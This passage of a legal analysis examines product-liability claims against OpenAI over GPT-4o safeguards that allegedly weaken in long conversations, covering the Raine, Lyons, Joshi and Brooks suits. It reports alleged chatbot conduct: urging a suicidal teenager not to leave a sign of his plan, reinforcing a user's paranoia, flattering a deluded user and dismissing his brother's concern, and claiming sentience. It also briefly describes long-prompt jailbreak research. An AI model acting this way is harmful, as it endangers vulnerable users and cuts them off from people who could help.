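California's rule is less certain. A defence-side article in the magazine Verdict (2006) asked what should happen under *Barker* if no better design existed when the maker built the product. The California Supreme Court had made feasibility one factor among several and allowed juries to judge a design with hindsight. It did not say clearly whether that hindsight extends to technology invented after the product was made. According to Twerski and Henderson, most American courts do not hold sellers responsible for information unavailable at the time of sale, though a small minority do.

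### When a safer model arrives later

Newer models are limited evidence that a safer design was possible in Adam Raine's case, even if the judge lets the jury hear about them. An article on the new volume, *Restatement Third, Torts*, points out that section 2(b) in most cases requires the alternative to have been available at the time of sale. A model from December 2025 does not show what OpenAI could have built by April of that year.

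The Texas phrase "reasonably achievable" helps plaintiffs somewhat. OpenAI announced a much-improved GPT-5 about two months after its statement on degradation. If the improvement came mainly from better training examples and tests, the company might have managed it a year earlier, had it looked for the problem. If it depended on a new and more capable base model, the company probably could not have. OpenAI may also have been working on the update for much longer than two months. Its engineers could testify about both points.

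The objection has almost no force for people who were harmed later. In their amended complaint of autumn 2025, the Raines alleged that OpenAI was still offering GPT-4o, including to minors, although GPT-5 had been out since August. For someone harmed by GPT-4o that November, the alternative was a product OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI would have to justify keeping the older model available, and its best reason would be that many users preferred it.

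### A product that helps more people than it harms

OpenAI might also argue that ChatGPT prevents more suicides than it contributes to, which could well be true. According to the complaint, Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. Nobody has a comparable count of people who decided against suicide after talking to it.

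The benefits that count in judging ChatGPT's design are those a safer version would have lost, so the design could be defective even if ChatGPT does far more good than harm. The second *Barker* test concerns the benefits of "the challenged design", and Twerski and Henderson likewise describe the usual comparison as one between the product and a safer version of it. A car's usefulness in getting people to hospital does not excuse a badly placed fuel tank if the maker could have put the tank somewhere safer.

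In an earlier Californian case that *Barker* discusses, the jury had to consider whether moving the fuel tank would have created a greater danger in other, more common accidents. Ending every conversation about suicide could also create a greater danger than it prevents, since most of those conversations may be harmless or even helpful. Safety summaries are much harder to criticize on this ground, because the user can go on talking and, by OpenAI's own account, barely notices the summaries.

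## What a developer's knowledge proves about foreseeability and cause

A family that proves OpenAI could have built a safer chatbot still has to show that the weak safeguard was a cause of a particular death. OpenAI's August 2025 statement is of limited help here because it is evidence of what the company knew, not of what caused anyone's death. The company's knowledge matters a great deal to some of the Raines' claims and very little to others.

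### Which claims depend on knowledge

A maker's knowledge matters least in strict liability for a defective design, where a maker that had no idea of the danger can still lose. Knowledge is only indirectly relevant there. For example, a company that knew of a weakness can hardly claim that nobody could have looked for a fix.

A failure-to-warn claim depends on the maker's knowledge even under strict liability. In California, the plaintiff must show that the maker knew of the risk, or could have known of it from the best scientific knowledge available when it distributed the product. In negligence, the jury considers what the maker knew or should have known, and what a careful maker would then have done.

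California also recognises a negligence claim against a maker that learns after a sale that its product is dangerous and fails to recall or repair it. That should help the Raines, because OpenAI could change GPT-4o on its own computers at any time. They would not have to prove that OpenAI knew of the weakness at launch, since knowledge gained in early 2025 could be enough if OpenAI still had time to act on it.

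Punitive damages require the most proof. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. That helps explain why the Raines' law firm, Edelson PC, emphasizes Sam Altman's personal decisions. Its *First Amended Complaint* alleges conscious disregard in both negligence claims.

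It is unsettled whether OpenAI "knew" what its classifiers allegedly recorded about Adam. A score that no employee read is weak evidence of conscious disregard, but a jury could easily find it careless to collect hundreds of such scores and do nothing with them.

### What OpenAI knew before April 2025

| Date | Event | Bearing on OpenAI's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Microsoft limits the length of Bing chats, which run on an OpenAI model | Long sessions cause trouble, though Microsoft described confusion, not lost safeguards |
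| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o | The Raines allege that OpenAI had tested it almost entirely with single prompts |
| 12 February 2025 | OpenAI revises its Model Spec | The text mentions self-harm instructions as a possible harm |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine dies | Later knowledge cannot show carelessness towards him |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-5 system card | It includes GPT-4o's lower score in multi-turn tests |
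| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI states that safety training may degrade | "We have learned over time" gives no date |

To use the August statement in a negligence claim, the Raines need to show that OpenAI knew or should have known before 11 April 2025 that GPT-4o's protections against self-harm weakened in long conversations. Without committing to a date, their lawyers allege that OpenAI either discovered the problem in its shortened testing and launched anyway, or "learned it in the ensuing months", which could include the four months after Adam died.

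Some of the plaintiffs' evidence of knowledge is weaker than it looks, because the statements they quote came after Adam's death and concerned other issues. OpenAI's admission that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time was about an overly flattering update, not about safeguards weakening in long use. OpenAI wrote it in late April 2025 and had released the update two weeks after Adam's death. Altman said that young people use ChatGPT as a therapist and that "we haven't figured that out yet" on a podcast in July 2025, while discussing whether chats should have the legal confidentiality of a conversation with a therapist.

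The February 2025 Model Spec is better evidence, because OpenAI wrote it while Adam was still alive. It warned that the assistant might cause harm simply by following instructions, and gave self-harm instructions as an example. That shows OpenAI understood the general danger, but not that it knew the danger grew as conversations got longer. The complaint in the Florida State University case has a similar gap. Joshi's lawyers allege that people inside OpenAI warned in 2024 that GPT-4o was sycophantic and manipulative, which is a different flaw from safeguards that weaken in long conversations.

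The family may find it easier to argue that OpenAI could have known. In April 2024, a month before GPT-4o's launch, Anthropic published research showing that a long prompt filled with invented exchanges could override a model's safety training. Such a prompt is a deliberate attack, unlike a teenager confiding in a chatbot for months, but the research gave every developer a reason to test long inputs.

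OpenAI can reply that the right tests did not exist yet. When it published scores for its October 2025 update, it marked the tests for mental health and emotional reliance as new since August. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February 2026, still described simulations of extended mental health conversations as new. However, OpenAI did not mark its two self-harm tests as new in October. Building a simulated conversation also takes effort more than scientific discovery, and a company should not be able to make a risk unknowable by declining to test for it.

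Discovery could settle much of this. The families will want test results sorted by conversation length, reports of earlier incidents, drafts of the August statement, and whatever its writers relied on when they wrote "over time".

### Whether the jury may hear about later fixes

OpenAI has improved its safeguards several times since Adam died, and his parents want to tell a jury about those changes. Whether that evidence is admissible depends partly on which court hears the case.

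Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning. The usual reason is that companies might hesitate to fix dangerous products if the fix could be used against them. A judge can still admit the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes it.

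California's own rule, section 1151 of the Evidence Code, bars evidence of later fixes only when it is offered to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured in a crash blamed the vehicle's aluminium gearbox, which the maker later switched to a stronger metal. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch. It reasoned that strict liability requires no culpable conduct, and that a mass manufacturer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to keep evidence out of one trial.

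*Raine* is in state court, so a jury could hear about the October 2025 update when it considers strict liability. The judge would tell jurors not to use it as proof of negligence, which is a hard instruction to follow. *Joshi* and *Lyons* are in federal court, where Rule 407 would probably exclude the update as evidence of either strict liability or negligence. But if the San Francisco court decides that ChatGPT is a service and dismisses the strict liability claims, the Raines could no longer rely on *Ault* to admit the update.

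OpenAI reported that the October update led to 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards. It also reported that more than 170 mental health experts had contributed. Its lawyers could use this to argue that the improvement took a long time and that a careful company would not have had it ready in 2024.

These rules cover repairs, and the August statement is only partly about repairs. The sentence about degradation describes a danger, so the families can offer it as OpenAI's own admission even in federal court. Many federal judges also treat tests run after an accident as outside these rules, which would help a plaintiff who wanted to use GPT-4o's multi-turn score. The rules also don't protect OpenAI against someone hurt after the October update, because the fix came before the injury.

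### Would the person have been unharmed had the safeguard held?

California juries decide whether a defect was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The defect does not have to be the only cause, but it ordinarily does not count if the same harm would have happened without it. When the alleged defect is a safeguard that weakened, the jury therefore has to decide whether the person would still have been harmed if the safeguard had worked as well late in the conversation as it did at the start.

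The plaintiff has to show that the chatbot would then have answered differently and that the different answer would have prevented the injury. It must be more likely than not that both are true, not just that each is true on its own.

The available figures make it hard to prove that a conversation's length caused a particular failure. In figures from Moore and colleagues, length accounted for only about 27% of GPT-5.4's failures to discourage self-harm in the longer conversations. At that rate, any given failure would probably have happened even in a short conversation. For length to be the more likely explanation, the failure rate in long conversations has to be more than double the rate in short ones.

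Suppose the safeguard's failure rate tripled in long use, so that there was a two-thirds chance that length explained the failure. If a safe answer had a 60% chance of preventing the death, the combined chance would be 40%. In medical cases, California appeal courts have refused to compensate patients for losing a less-than-even chance of survival, so a family with that evidence might recover nothing.

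Averages do not decide individual cases, though, and chatbots leave unusually good records. If OpenAI kept the version that Adam used, an expert could run his later messages through it many times, with and without the earlier conversation, and compare the answers. GPT-4o might well pass the doubling test, since its average risk score nearly tripled in the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, although that score does not measure how often the model fails.

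No rerun can show what Adam would have done after a better answer, but the family has some evidence. Edelson PC alleges that he wrote about leaving a sign of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. If the transcripts confirm this, he still hoped someone would intervene, and a different answer might have let that happen.

That exchange helps the Raines' wider case more than it helps a claim that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long use. They can blame the missing automatic stop, or the instruction to stay in the conversation, without proving that ChatGPT would have answered better a few hundred messages earlier.

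### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. According to PC Gamer, the company argued that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It cited the times ChatGPT had referred him to help, his history before he used ChatGPT, and the company's terms of use.

According to the claim about referrals, ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it had filed the transcripts under seal and that the family's complaint quoted them selectively. The referrals are evidence that the safeguard often worked. But Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, by his lawyers' count, so even if each referral answered a different mention, about half of the mentions received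 no referral.

The timing of the referrals matters more than their number. If they were frequent in the autumn and rare by April, they would change from OpenAI's best fact into the family's best proof of degradation. If they continued at the same rate until he died, degradation probably did not cause his death. In either case, the referrals would not excuse a dangerous answer, just as a pharmacist's hundred correct prescriptions do not excuse one that poisons somebody.

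OpenAI also argued that Adam had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT. The family's own complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. His vulnerability does not legally excuse OpenAI, because a defendant is responsible for hurting a fragile person even if a sturdier one would have been unharmed. But OpenAI can use that history to argue that he might have died anyway, and his parents can answer that he had lived with those thoughts for about five years and died within months of confiding in ChatGPT.

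OpenAI also said in the filing, according to Insurance Journal, that Adam told ChatGPT he had reached out to people around him and been ignored. This could reduce what OpenAI pays, because since 1986 defendants in California have paid for non-financial losses, such as the loss of a child's love and companionship, only in proportion to their own share of fault. If a jury valued those losses at $10 million and assigned OpenAI 40% of the fault, OpenAI would owe $4 million. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

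OpenAI's weakest argument relies on its terms of use. Davies (2025), in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*, reports that the company said Adam needed his parents' consent and should not have bypassed ChatGPT's protections. In California, however, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if the maker proves that the misuse was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had written rules for how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users and built a classifier to detect them, so it foresaw that they would use ChatGPT, whatever its terms prohibited. It must have expected teenagers to ignore a consent rule that, according to the family, it did not enforce. California also lets minors cancel most contracts.

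If Adam did deliberately get around a safeguard, OpenAI has a better argument, because a bypass is a different kind of failure from a gradual weakening and might have had nothing to do with the length of the conversation. The jury could also assign Adam some of the fault. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a victim's own carelessness reduces damages in strict liability but does not bar the claim. Jurors would compare Adam with a reasonably careful 16-year-old in his situation rather than with an adult.

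### Suicide as an intervening act

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that broke the chain of causation between a defendant's negligence and the death. In 1960, a California appeals court made an exception for cases where the defendant's negligence caused an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. Hospitals and psychiatrists can also be liable for a patient's suicide because they have taken charge of the patient's care.

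OpenAI's most useful precedent on this point may be *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Pastors had counselled a suicidal young man, and after he died his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not professional therapists had no such duty. OpenAI could argue that because a chatbot is not a therapist either, the company has no duty to make it keep mentioning a hotline.

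Much of the degradation researchers have measured is this loss of protective answers, so *Nally* is a serious obstacle to a negligence claim based on missing referrals. The case helps OpenAI much less if ChatGPT encouraged Adam or gave him instructions, as his parents allege, because the pastors in *Nally* were accused of failing to help, and no product was involved.

The old rule about free choice also applies poorly to a failed suicide safeguard. An intervening act generally does not protect a defendant whose conduct was careless because it risked that act. For example, a hospital that leaves a psychiatric ward's window unlocked cannot blame the patient for climbing out. OpenAI built the safeguard because some users might harm themselves, so it cannot easily argue that self-harm was unforeseeable.

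### When the user harms someone else

*Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* arose after Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut on 5 August 2025. The plaintiffs allege that he had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o and that it reinforced his belief that his family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court over his suicide, and a separate state-court suit concerns his mother's killing.

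OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state one, and he refused on 13 April 2026. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that failure to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. He was deciding only whether the two cases overlapped enough to dismiss or pause the federal one, and he did not rule on whether OpenAI had known of either risk.

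His point still affects what the August statement can prove. OpenAI's example of degradation concerned a user who had mentioned suicidal intent. That is good evidence about suicide, but a family suing over a killing would need more, such as internal reports of chatbots feeding users' paranoia. The statement also came three weeks after Soelberg and his mother died, so his estate, like the Raines, would be relying on a statement made after the death.

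In other ways, a victim who never used the chatbot has an easier case. Adams had not accepted any terms of use or misused the product, and California has allowed bystanders to sue in strict liability since 1969. The crime makes the case harder, because courts hesitate to hold a company responsible for someone else's deliberate violence unless the company could have foreseen that kind of act.

OpenAI relies on this in *Joshi*. On 17 April 2025, six days after Adam Raine died, a student shot and killed two people at Florida State University and seriously wounded five. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI and the alleged gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in Florida in May 2026. Joshi's lawyers argue that Ikner's conversations, taken "cumulatively", would have shown any thinking human that he was planning an attack. They allege that ChatGPT either failed to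 "connect the dots" or was never designed to.

This claim is about warning signs scattered over months, not safeguards that weaken, so the lawyers do not have to show that ChatGPT would have answered any one question differently in a new chat. But they will have difficulty showing that the pattern was visible before the shooting. Brown points out in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* that Ikner also asked about homework, exercise and dating, and that ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist and twice gave him a suicide hotline.

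Brown also argues that Ikner could have found the same information with an ordinary internet search, so refusing to answer would not have stopped him. The argument is strong for facts, which are the same wherever someone finds them. It is weaker in a case like Soelberg's, because a search engine does not spend months agreeing with a user that his mother is plotting against him. It also does not rebut Joshi's claim that OpenAI should have passed the conversations to a human reviewer. Causation there depends on whether a reviewer would have understood the danger and reached the police in time.

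OpenAI moved to dismiss Joshi's suit, denying any duty to warn. Joshi responded that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Public reports showed no ruling by early December 2026. In August, a survivor of the shooting filed a separate federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

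### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316, which Michael Lines cites in his suit, has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". A developer whose safeguards degraded therefore cannot defend itself there by arguing that nobody at the company chose the unsafe answer and the model acted on its own.

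AB 316 bars OpenAI from arguing that it is not responsible because GPT-4o caused the harm on its own. The statute still allows other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI may therefore argue that no reasonable developer could have predicted what GPT-4o wrote, which in practice is a similar argument with a higher burden of persuasion. AB 316 also does not help a plaintiff prove what OpenAI knew in early 2025.

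The law took effect after Adam Raine and Soelberg died, and California courts generally presume that new statutes do not apply to earlier events, so OpenAI could dispute whether the law covers their cases. It may not need to, because its defence in *Raine* blames Adam and the people around him, not the model.

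## Whether a warning would be enough

Even if the Raines cannot prove that a safer ChatGPT was feasible, they can argue that OpenAI should have told users that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations. OpenAI might cite any warnings in its defence, arguing that users knew the product's limits and chose to rely on it anyway.

### What the law requires

Under section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving them out made it not reasonably safe. According to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, this test is less clear than the one for designs. The reviewer supports a proposal by Henderson and Twerski to require plaintiffs to offer a "reasonable alternative warning".

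Under the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the plaintiff must prove that the maker knew or could have known of the risk, and that the risk was a substantial danger in foreseeable use. The plaintiff must also prove that ordinary consumers would not have recognised the risk and that the lack of an adequate warning was a substantial factor in the harm.

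The California Supreme Court addressed the knowledge requirement in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician, blamed his lung disease on asbestos at the naval shipyard where he worked from 1941 to 1976. The court let the manufacturers offer evidence that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products. It reasoned that a company cannot warn of something nobody could know.

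The court still made strict liability harder to avoid than negligence. A careful company whose own tests found no danger might reasonably decide not to warn, and so escape a negligence claim, but it would be strictly liable if the scientific community knew of the danger. OpenAI therefore could not rely on its own reassuring tests if outside researchers had already established the weakness.

### Dangers discovered after the sale

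Under Section 10 of the Restatement (Third), a seller must warn of a danger after a sale when four conditions are met. The seller knows or should know of a substantial risk. It can identify the people at risk, and they are probably unaware of the danger. A warning can reach them, and they can act on it. Finally, the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The Minnesota Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018), a case about a fire in a home ventilator. The company that made the ventilator's motor knew of about 10 other fires. But it had sold its motors to another manufacturer and had no record of the ventilators' owners, so the court held that it had no duty to warn them.

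OpenAI is in almost the opposite position, because it can put a message on every user's screen within hours. It could most plausibly dispute the condition about whether a user in crisis can act on a warning.

A warning may also not be enough when the company could repair the product. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025) cites a 1972 case in which a manufacturer told the owners of its machinery about safety problems and offered to correct them for $500. The appeal court held that a jury could still find the manufacturer negligent for not making the repairs. OpenAI can update ChatGPT itself, so it has less excuse than that manufacturer for only giving a warning.

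### When a safer design was possible

In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a majority of the Texas Supreme Court upheld a jury's finding that a tyre was defectively designed, even though it carried a warning label. Roberto Martinez was fitting the 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded. The label warned against ever doing this and showed a worker thrown into the air. Goodrich, the manufacturer, argued that the tyre was safe for anyone who followed the warning. The jury had heard that a stronger wire in the tyre's edge would have prevented the explosion, and that competitors had adopted it by the early 1980s.

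Goodrich relied on an older Restatement rule that let sellers assume people would read and heed a warning. The Restatement (Third) rejects that rule because people may never see a warning, be inattentive, or lack the motivation to follow it. If a safer design is reasonable, the maker must adopt it rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant risk. If no such design is available, an adequate warning will "normally be sufficient". In *Martinez*, the majority treated the label as one factor for the jury to weigh, while the dissenting justices would have held that it made the tyre reasonably safe.

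A warning would help OpenAI most if the company convinced the jury that no reasonable change to GPT-4o would have made much difference. If a feature like safety summaries was feasible at the time, a warning would not excuse leaving it out. It could still help OpenAI under the consumer-expectations test, since a person who has read that the safeguards weaken in long use can hardly expect them to keep working as well.

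### The notices OpenAI already gives

OpenAI's August 2025 blog post describes the danger specifically, but it is a poor warning. The passage about long conversations appears far down a long page that few ChatGPT users had reason to open, and OpenAI followed it with plans for improvement rather than advice on what users should do in the meantime.

The terms of use that OpenAI cites in *Raine* are even less of a warning. They prohibit conduct such as bypassing the protections, but a user who read and obeyed them would not learn that the protections can weaken without any bypass.

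A line stating that ChatGPT can make mistakes is at least visible during a conversation. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, discusses whether that line is enough to protect people who come to treat a chatbot as a person. It probably isn't enough to warn users that safeguards can weaken in long use, because most people would take it to mean wrong dates or bad arithmetic. In *Anderson*, the court observed that companies could escape liability too easily if "overly broad, and thus practically useless" warnings counted.

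OpenAI's prompt to take a break during very long sessions is better timed, but the company describes it only as a nudge. A user could easily take it as advice about tiredness or screen time.

A chatbot's own messages can also undercut an on-screen warning. Allan Brooks, an Ontario businessman, alleges that he spent more than 300 hours with ChatGPT over 21 days in 2025, believing he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* in his case, he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and ChatGPT reassured him every time. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered "Not even remotely crazy." A general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would have done little to counter this repeated reassurance.

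### Whether reminders change behaviour

The best recent experiment suggests that a warning works when it gives people new information. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults exchange a few messages with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and hide that goal.

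| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label alone made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. The European Union has required that kind of notice since August 2026. Few users know that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long use, so a warning might work more like the disclosure that halved the effect. But the participants discussed politics in short chats rather than confiding in a chatbot for months, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the disclosure may work less well as people get used to it.

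Other evidence is mixed. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites studies in which disclaimers made people more cautious and less reliant on AI. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people, found that moving or emphasising a disclaimer made no significant difference, and that some people took it as a sign of honesty. The survey is too weak to settle much, because participants who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, nearly as high as those who saw one.

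Reminders that a chatbot is not human might even hurt some users. In a commentary described by Michigan State University (2026), Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo call for research on how these reminders affect emotional dependence. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, they argue that a reminder could deepen the distress of someone who turned to the chatbot out of loneliness. Campos-Castillo notes that one young person who died by suicide had written of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality. Their argument is a hypothesis, not an experimental result, but it is a good reason to test a warning on vulnerable users before relying on it.

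The chatbot can also undo the reminder by misrepresenting its own sentience. In the chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations went on more than 50% longer after messages that did this. The correlation may not be causal, since people who were already absorbed may have prompted such claims.

### What an adequate warning would contain

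A plaintiff might propose a warning like this: "ChatGPT's safety protections can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT may agree with dangerous ideas or stop suggesting help. If you are thinking about suicide, contact someone you trust or, in the US, call or text 988."

It is harder to say whether the warning should tell people to start a new chat. A restart may help with one model and backfire with another, so OpenAI would have to test each model before giving that advice.

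A warning's timing matters as much as its wording. A notice at sign-up reaches people while they are calm, but they may have forgotten it months later. People soon stop noticing a warning that appears in every chat, and Open Casebook notes that too many warnings can desensitise or confuse them. It would be better to warn people soon after the first signs of risk and remind them if the conversation continues. OpenAI's systems were allegedly flagging Adam's messages by December 2024, when he may still have been receptive. Like an automatic stop, the warning should come from software outside the model.

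For a child, a warning would probably be most useful if it went to a parent, who is more likely to be in a state to read it and can limit how long the child spends with the chatbot. This only works if OpenAI knows which account belongs to the parent. An alert about a particular conversation would also reduce the child's privacy, but a general notice to parents that long conversations are riskier would not.

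OpenAI also supplies its models to businesses that build their own chatbots. A supplier can sometimes satisfy its duty by warning a knowledgeable intermediary. The American Law Institute, describing a Utah Supreme Court ruling, reports that such an intermediary may need knowledge "equal to that of the supplier". A business told only that safeguards "may degrade" does not have equal knowledge. It would need to know how often OpenAI's safeguards fail at different conversation lengths, so that it could set its own limits or choose another model.

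### Would the user have heeded it?

In California, a company is not liable for failing to warn if the injury would have happened even with an adequate warning. As ALFA International's *Danger! Danger! Will Robinson* explains, some other states help plaintiffs with a "heeding presumption", which assumes that the person would have followed a proper warning unless the defendant shows otherwise. *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, written while the Restatement (Third) was still a draft, reports that most courts then presumed causation.

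Even that presumption may not help a family much. The dissent in *GMC v. Saenz on Behalf of Saenz*, a Texas case, quotes a rule that lets a defendant rebut it by showing that the user was intoxicated or "lax in judgment". A developer would surely argue that a suicidal or psychotic user was no more likely than such a user to follow a warning.

In *GMC v. Saenz on Behalf of Saenz* (1994), a majority of the Texas Supreme Court overturned a judgment against General Motors over a fatal truck accident. The plaintiffs blamed inadequate instructions, but the accident would not have happened if people had followed the instructions the company gave. OpenAI could argue by analogy that Adam, who had allegedly received many referrals to outside help, would have ignored one more message. His parents can answer that a hotline number is not a warning about ChatGPT. A teenager might reject the number and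 still want to know that the chatbot he trusted was becoming less safe.

Brooks has better evidence than most plaintiffs that he might have listened to a clear warning from outside the conversation. He kept asking whether his discovery was real, and he began to give up the belief after Google's Gemini put the chance of that at close to zero. But he had also told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was manic, and ChatGPT talked him out of taking his brother's concern seriously.

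OpenAI would take a risk by arguing that users in crisis ignore warnings, because proof that nobody would have heeded a warning would also support the family's argument for a safeguard that does not depend on one. In *Saenz*, the Texas court remarked that people often "fail to follow basic warnings and instructions", and in *Martinez* it quoted that remark as a reason to require safer designs.

### California's companion-chatbot law

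California's *Senate Bill No. 243*, which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, requires some warnings. It applies to chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, though OpenAI might dispute this.

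Under California's companion chatbot law, an operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI. At least every three hours of continuing use, it must also remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Adults are entitled to a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. The law does not explain how to apply that test, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025). Operators must also disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

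An earlier version, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required the reminders for every user, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. The narrower law would do little for someone like Brooks, who was 48 and spent an average of about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT. Had it been in force, it might not have helped Adam much either. At 3.7 hours a day, he would have seen at most one reminder a day, and perhaps none if he split his use into shorter sittings. The reminder also would not have included a warning about weakening safeguards.

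The crisis protocol requirement is more demanding. An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users without maintaining a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of it. A plaintiff could argue that a protocol the operator knows will weaken in long conversations is not one for "preventing" such content. The operator could reply that the law requires a protocol, not perfect results.

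From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Those figures will not show whether safeguards weaken in long use, because the law does not require them to report how many referrals the chatbot missed or how long the conversations were.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes the potential for large claims. If each missed reminder were a separate violation, a teenager who was not sent two required reminders a day for 30 days could claim $60,000, but the law does not define a violation that precisely. Its duties are in addition to those under other laws, so an operator that delivered every reminder on time could still face a design-defect claim.

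## How different liability rules change the incentive to test and fix

Liability rules affect what developers do before anyone gets hurt, even though courts apply them afterward. A developer that must pay for harm caused by weakened safeguards, whether or not it knew about them, has a reason to look for the weakness. Making it pay only for weaknesses it already knew about discourages it from looking, because finding one could make it liable.

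### An invented example

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot, and there is a 50% chance that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. If they do, users will suffer $30 million of harm. The developer can find out for certain by spending $2 million on tests of whole conversations, and a complete fix costs $10 million.

If the developer neither tests nor fixes, the expected harm is $15 million. Testing costs $2 million, and half the time the developer must also buy the $10 million fix, so the average cost is $7 million. Installing the fix without testing would cost $10 million every time. Testing is therefore the best choice for society, but the liability rule determines whether it is also the cheapest for the developer.

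| Rule | Developer's expected cost if it does not test | If it tests and fixes | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $0 | $7 million | Not testing |
| Liability only for known defects | $0 | $7 million | Not testing |
| Negligence with a duty to test | $15 million | $7 million | Testing |
| Strict liability | $15 million | $7 million | Testing |
| Safe harbour for developers that test whole conversations and fix what they find, with strict liability for the rest | $15 million | $7 million | Testing |

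Under immunity, only conscience or the fear of losing customers would lead the developer to test. Under strict liability, the developer pays the full cost of the harm, so its interest matches society's. Steven Shavell proved a general version of this result in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), as Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) recount in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*.

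"Strict liability" in the table means paying for all the harm the weakness causes, which is stricter than American design-defect law. For now, most design claims are closer to the negligence row. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a truly strict rule, like the one for manufacturing defects, is still a viable option for AI.

### When only known defects count

If developers are liable only for defects they know about, testing exposes them to liability. A developer that finds the weakness must pay to fix it or face $30 million in claims, but would owe nothing if it had never tested.

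Henderson and colleagues warn that liability rules based on a company's state of mind may discourage developers from examining what their models output and why. Correcting a model may also create evidence that the company knew of the problem. They point out that in defamation law, a company may be liable if it knows its model keeps repeating a particular falsehood, but perhaps not if it knows only that the model sometimes gets facts wrong. A court that took the same approach to safeguards might find OpenAI's August 2025 statement too general to show the knowledge required for liability.

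Courts can partly close this gap through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. This would apply to a developer that suspected a weakness and cancelled the test, but probably not to one that never thought to test long conversations.

### How a duty to test restores the incentive

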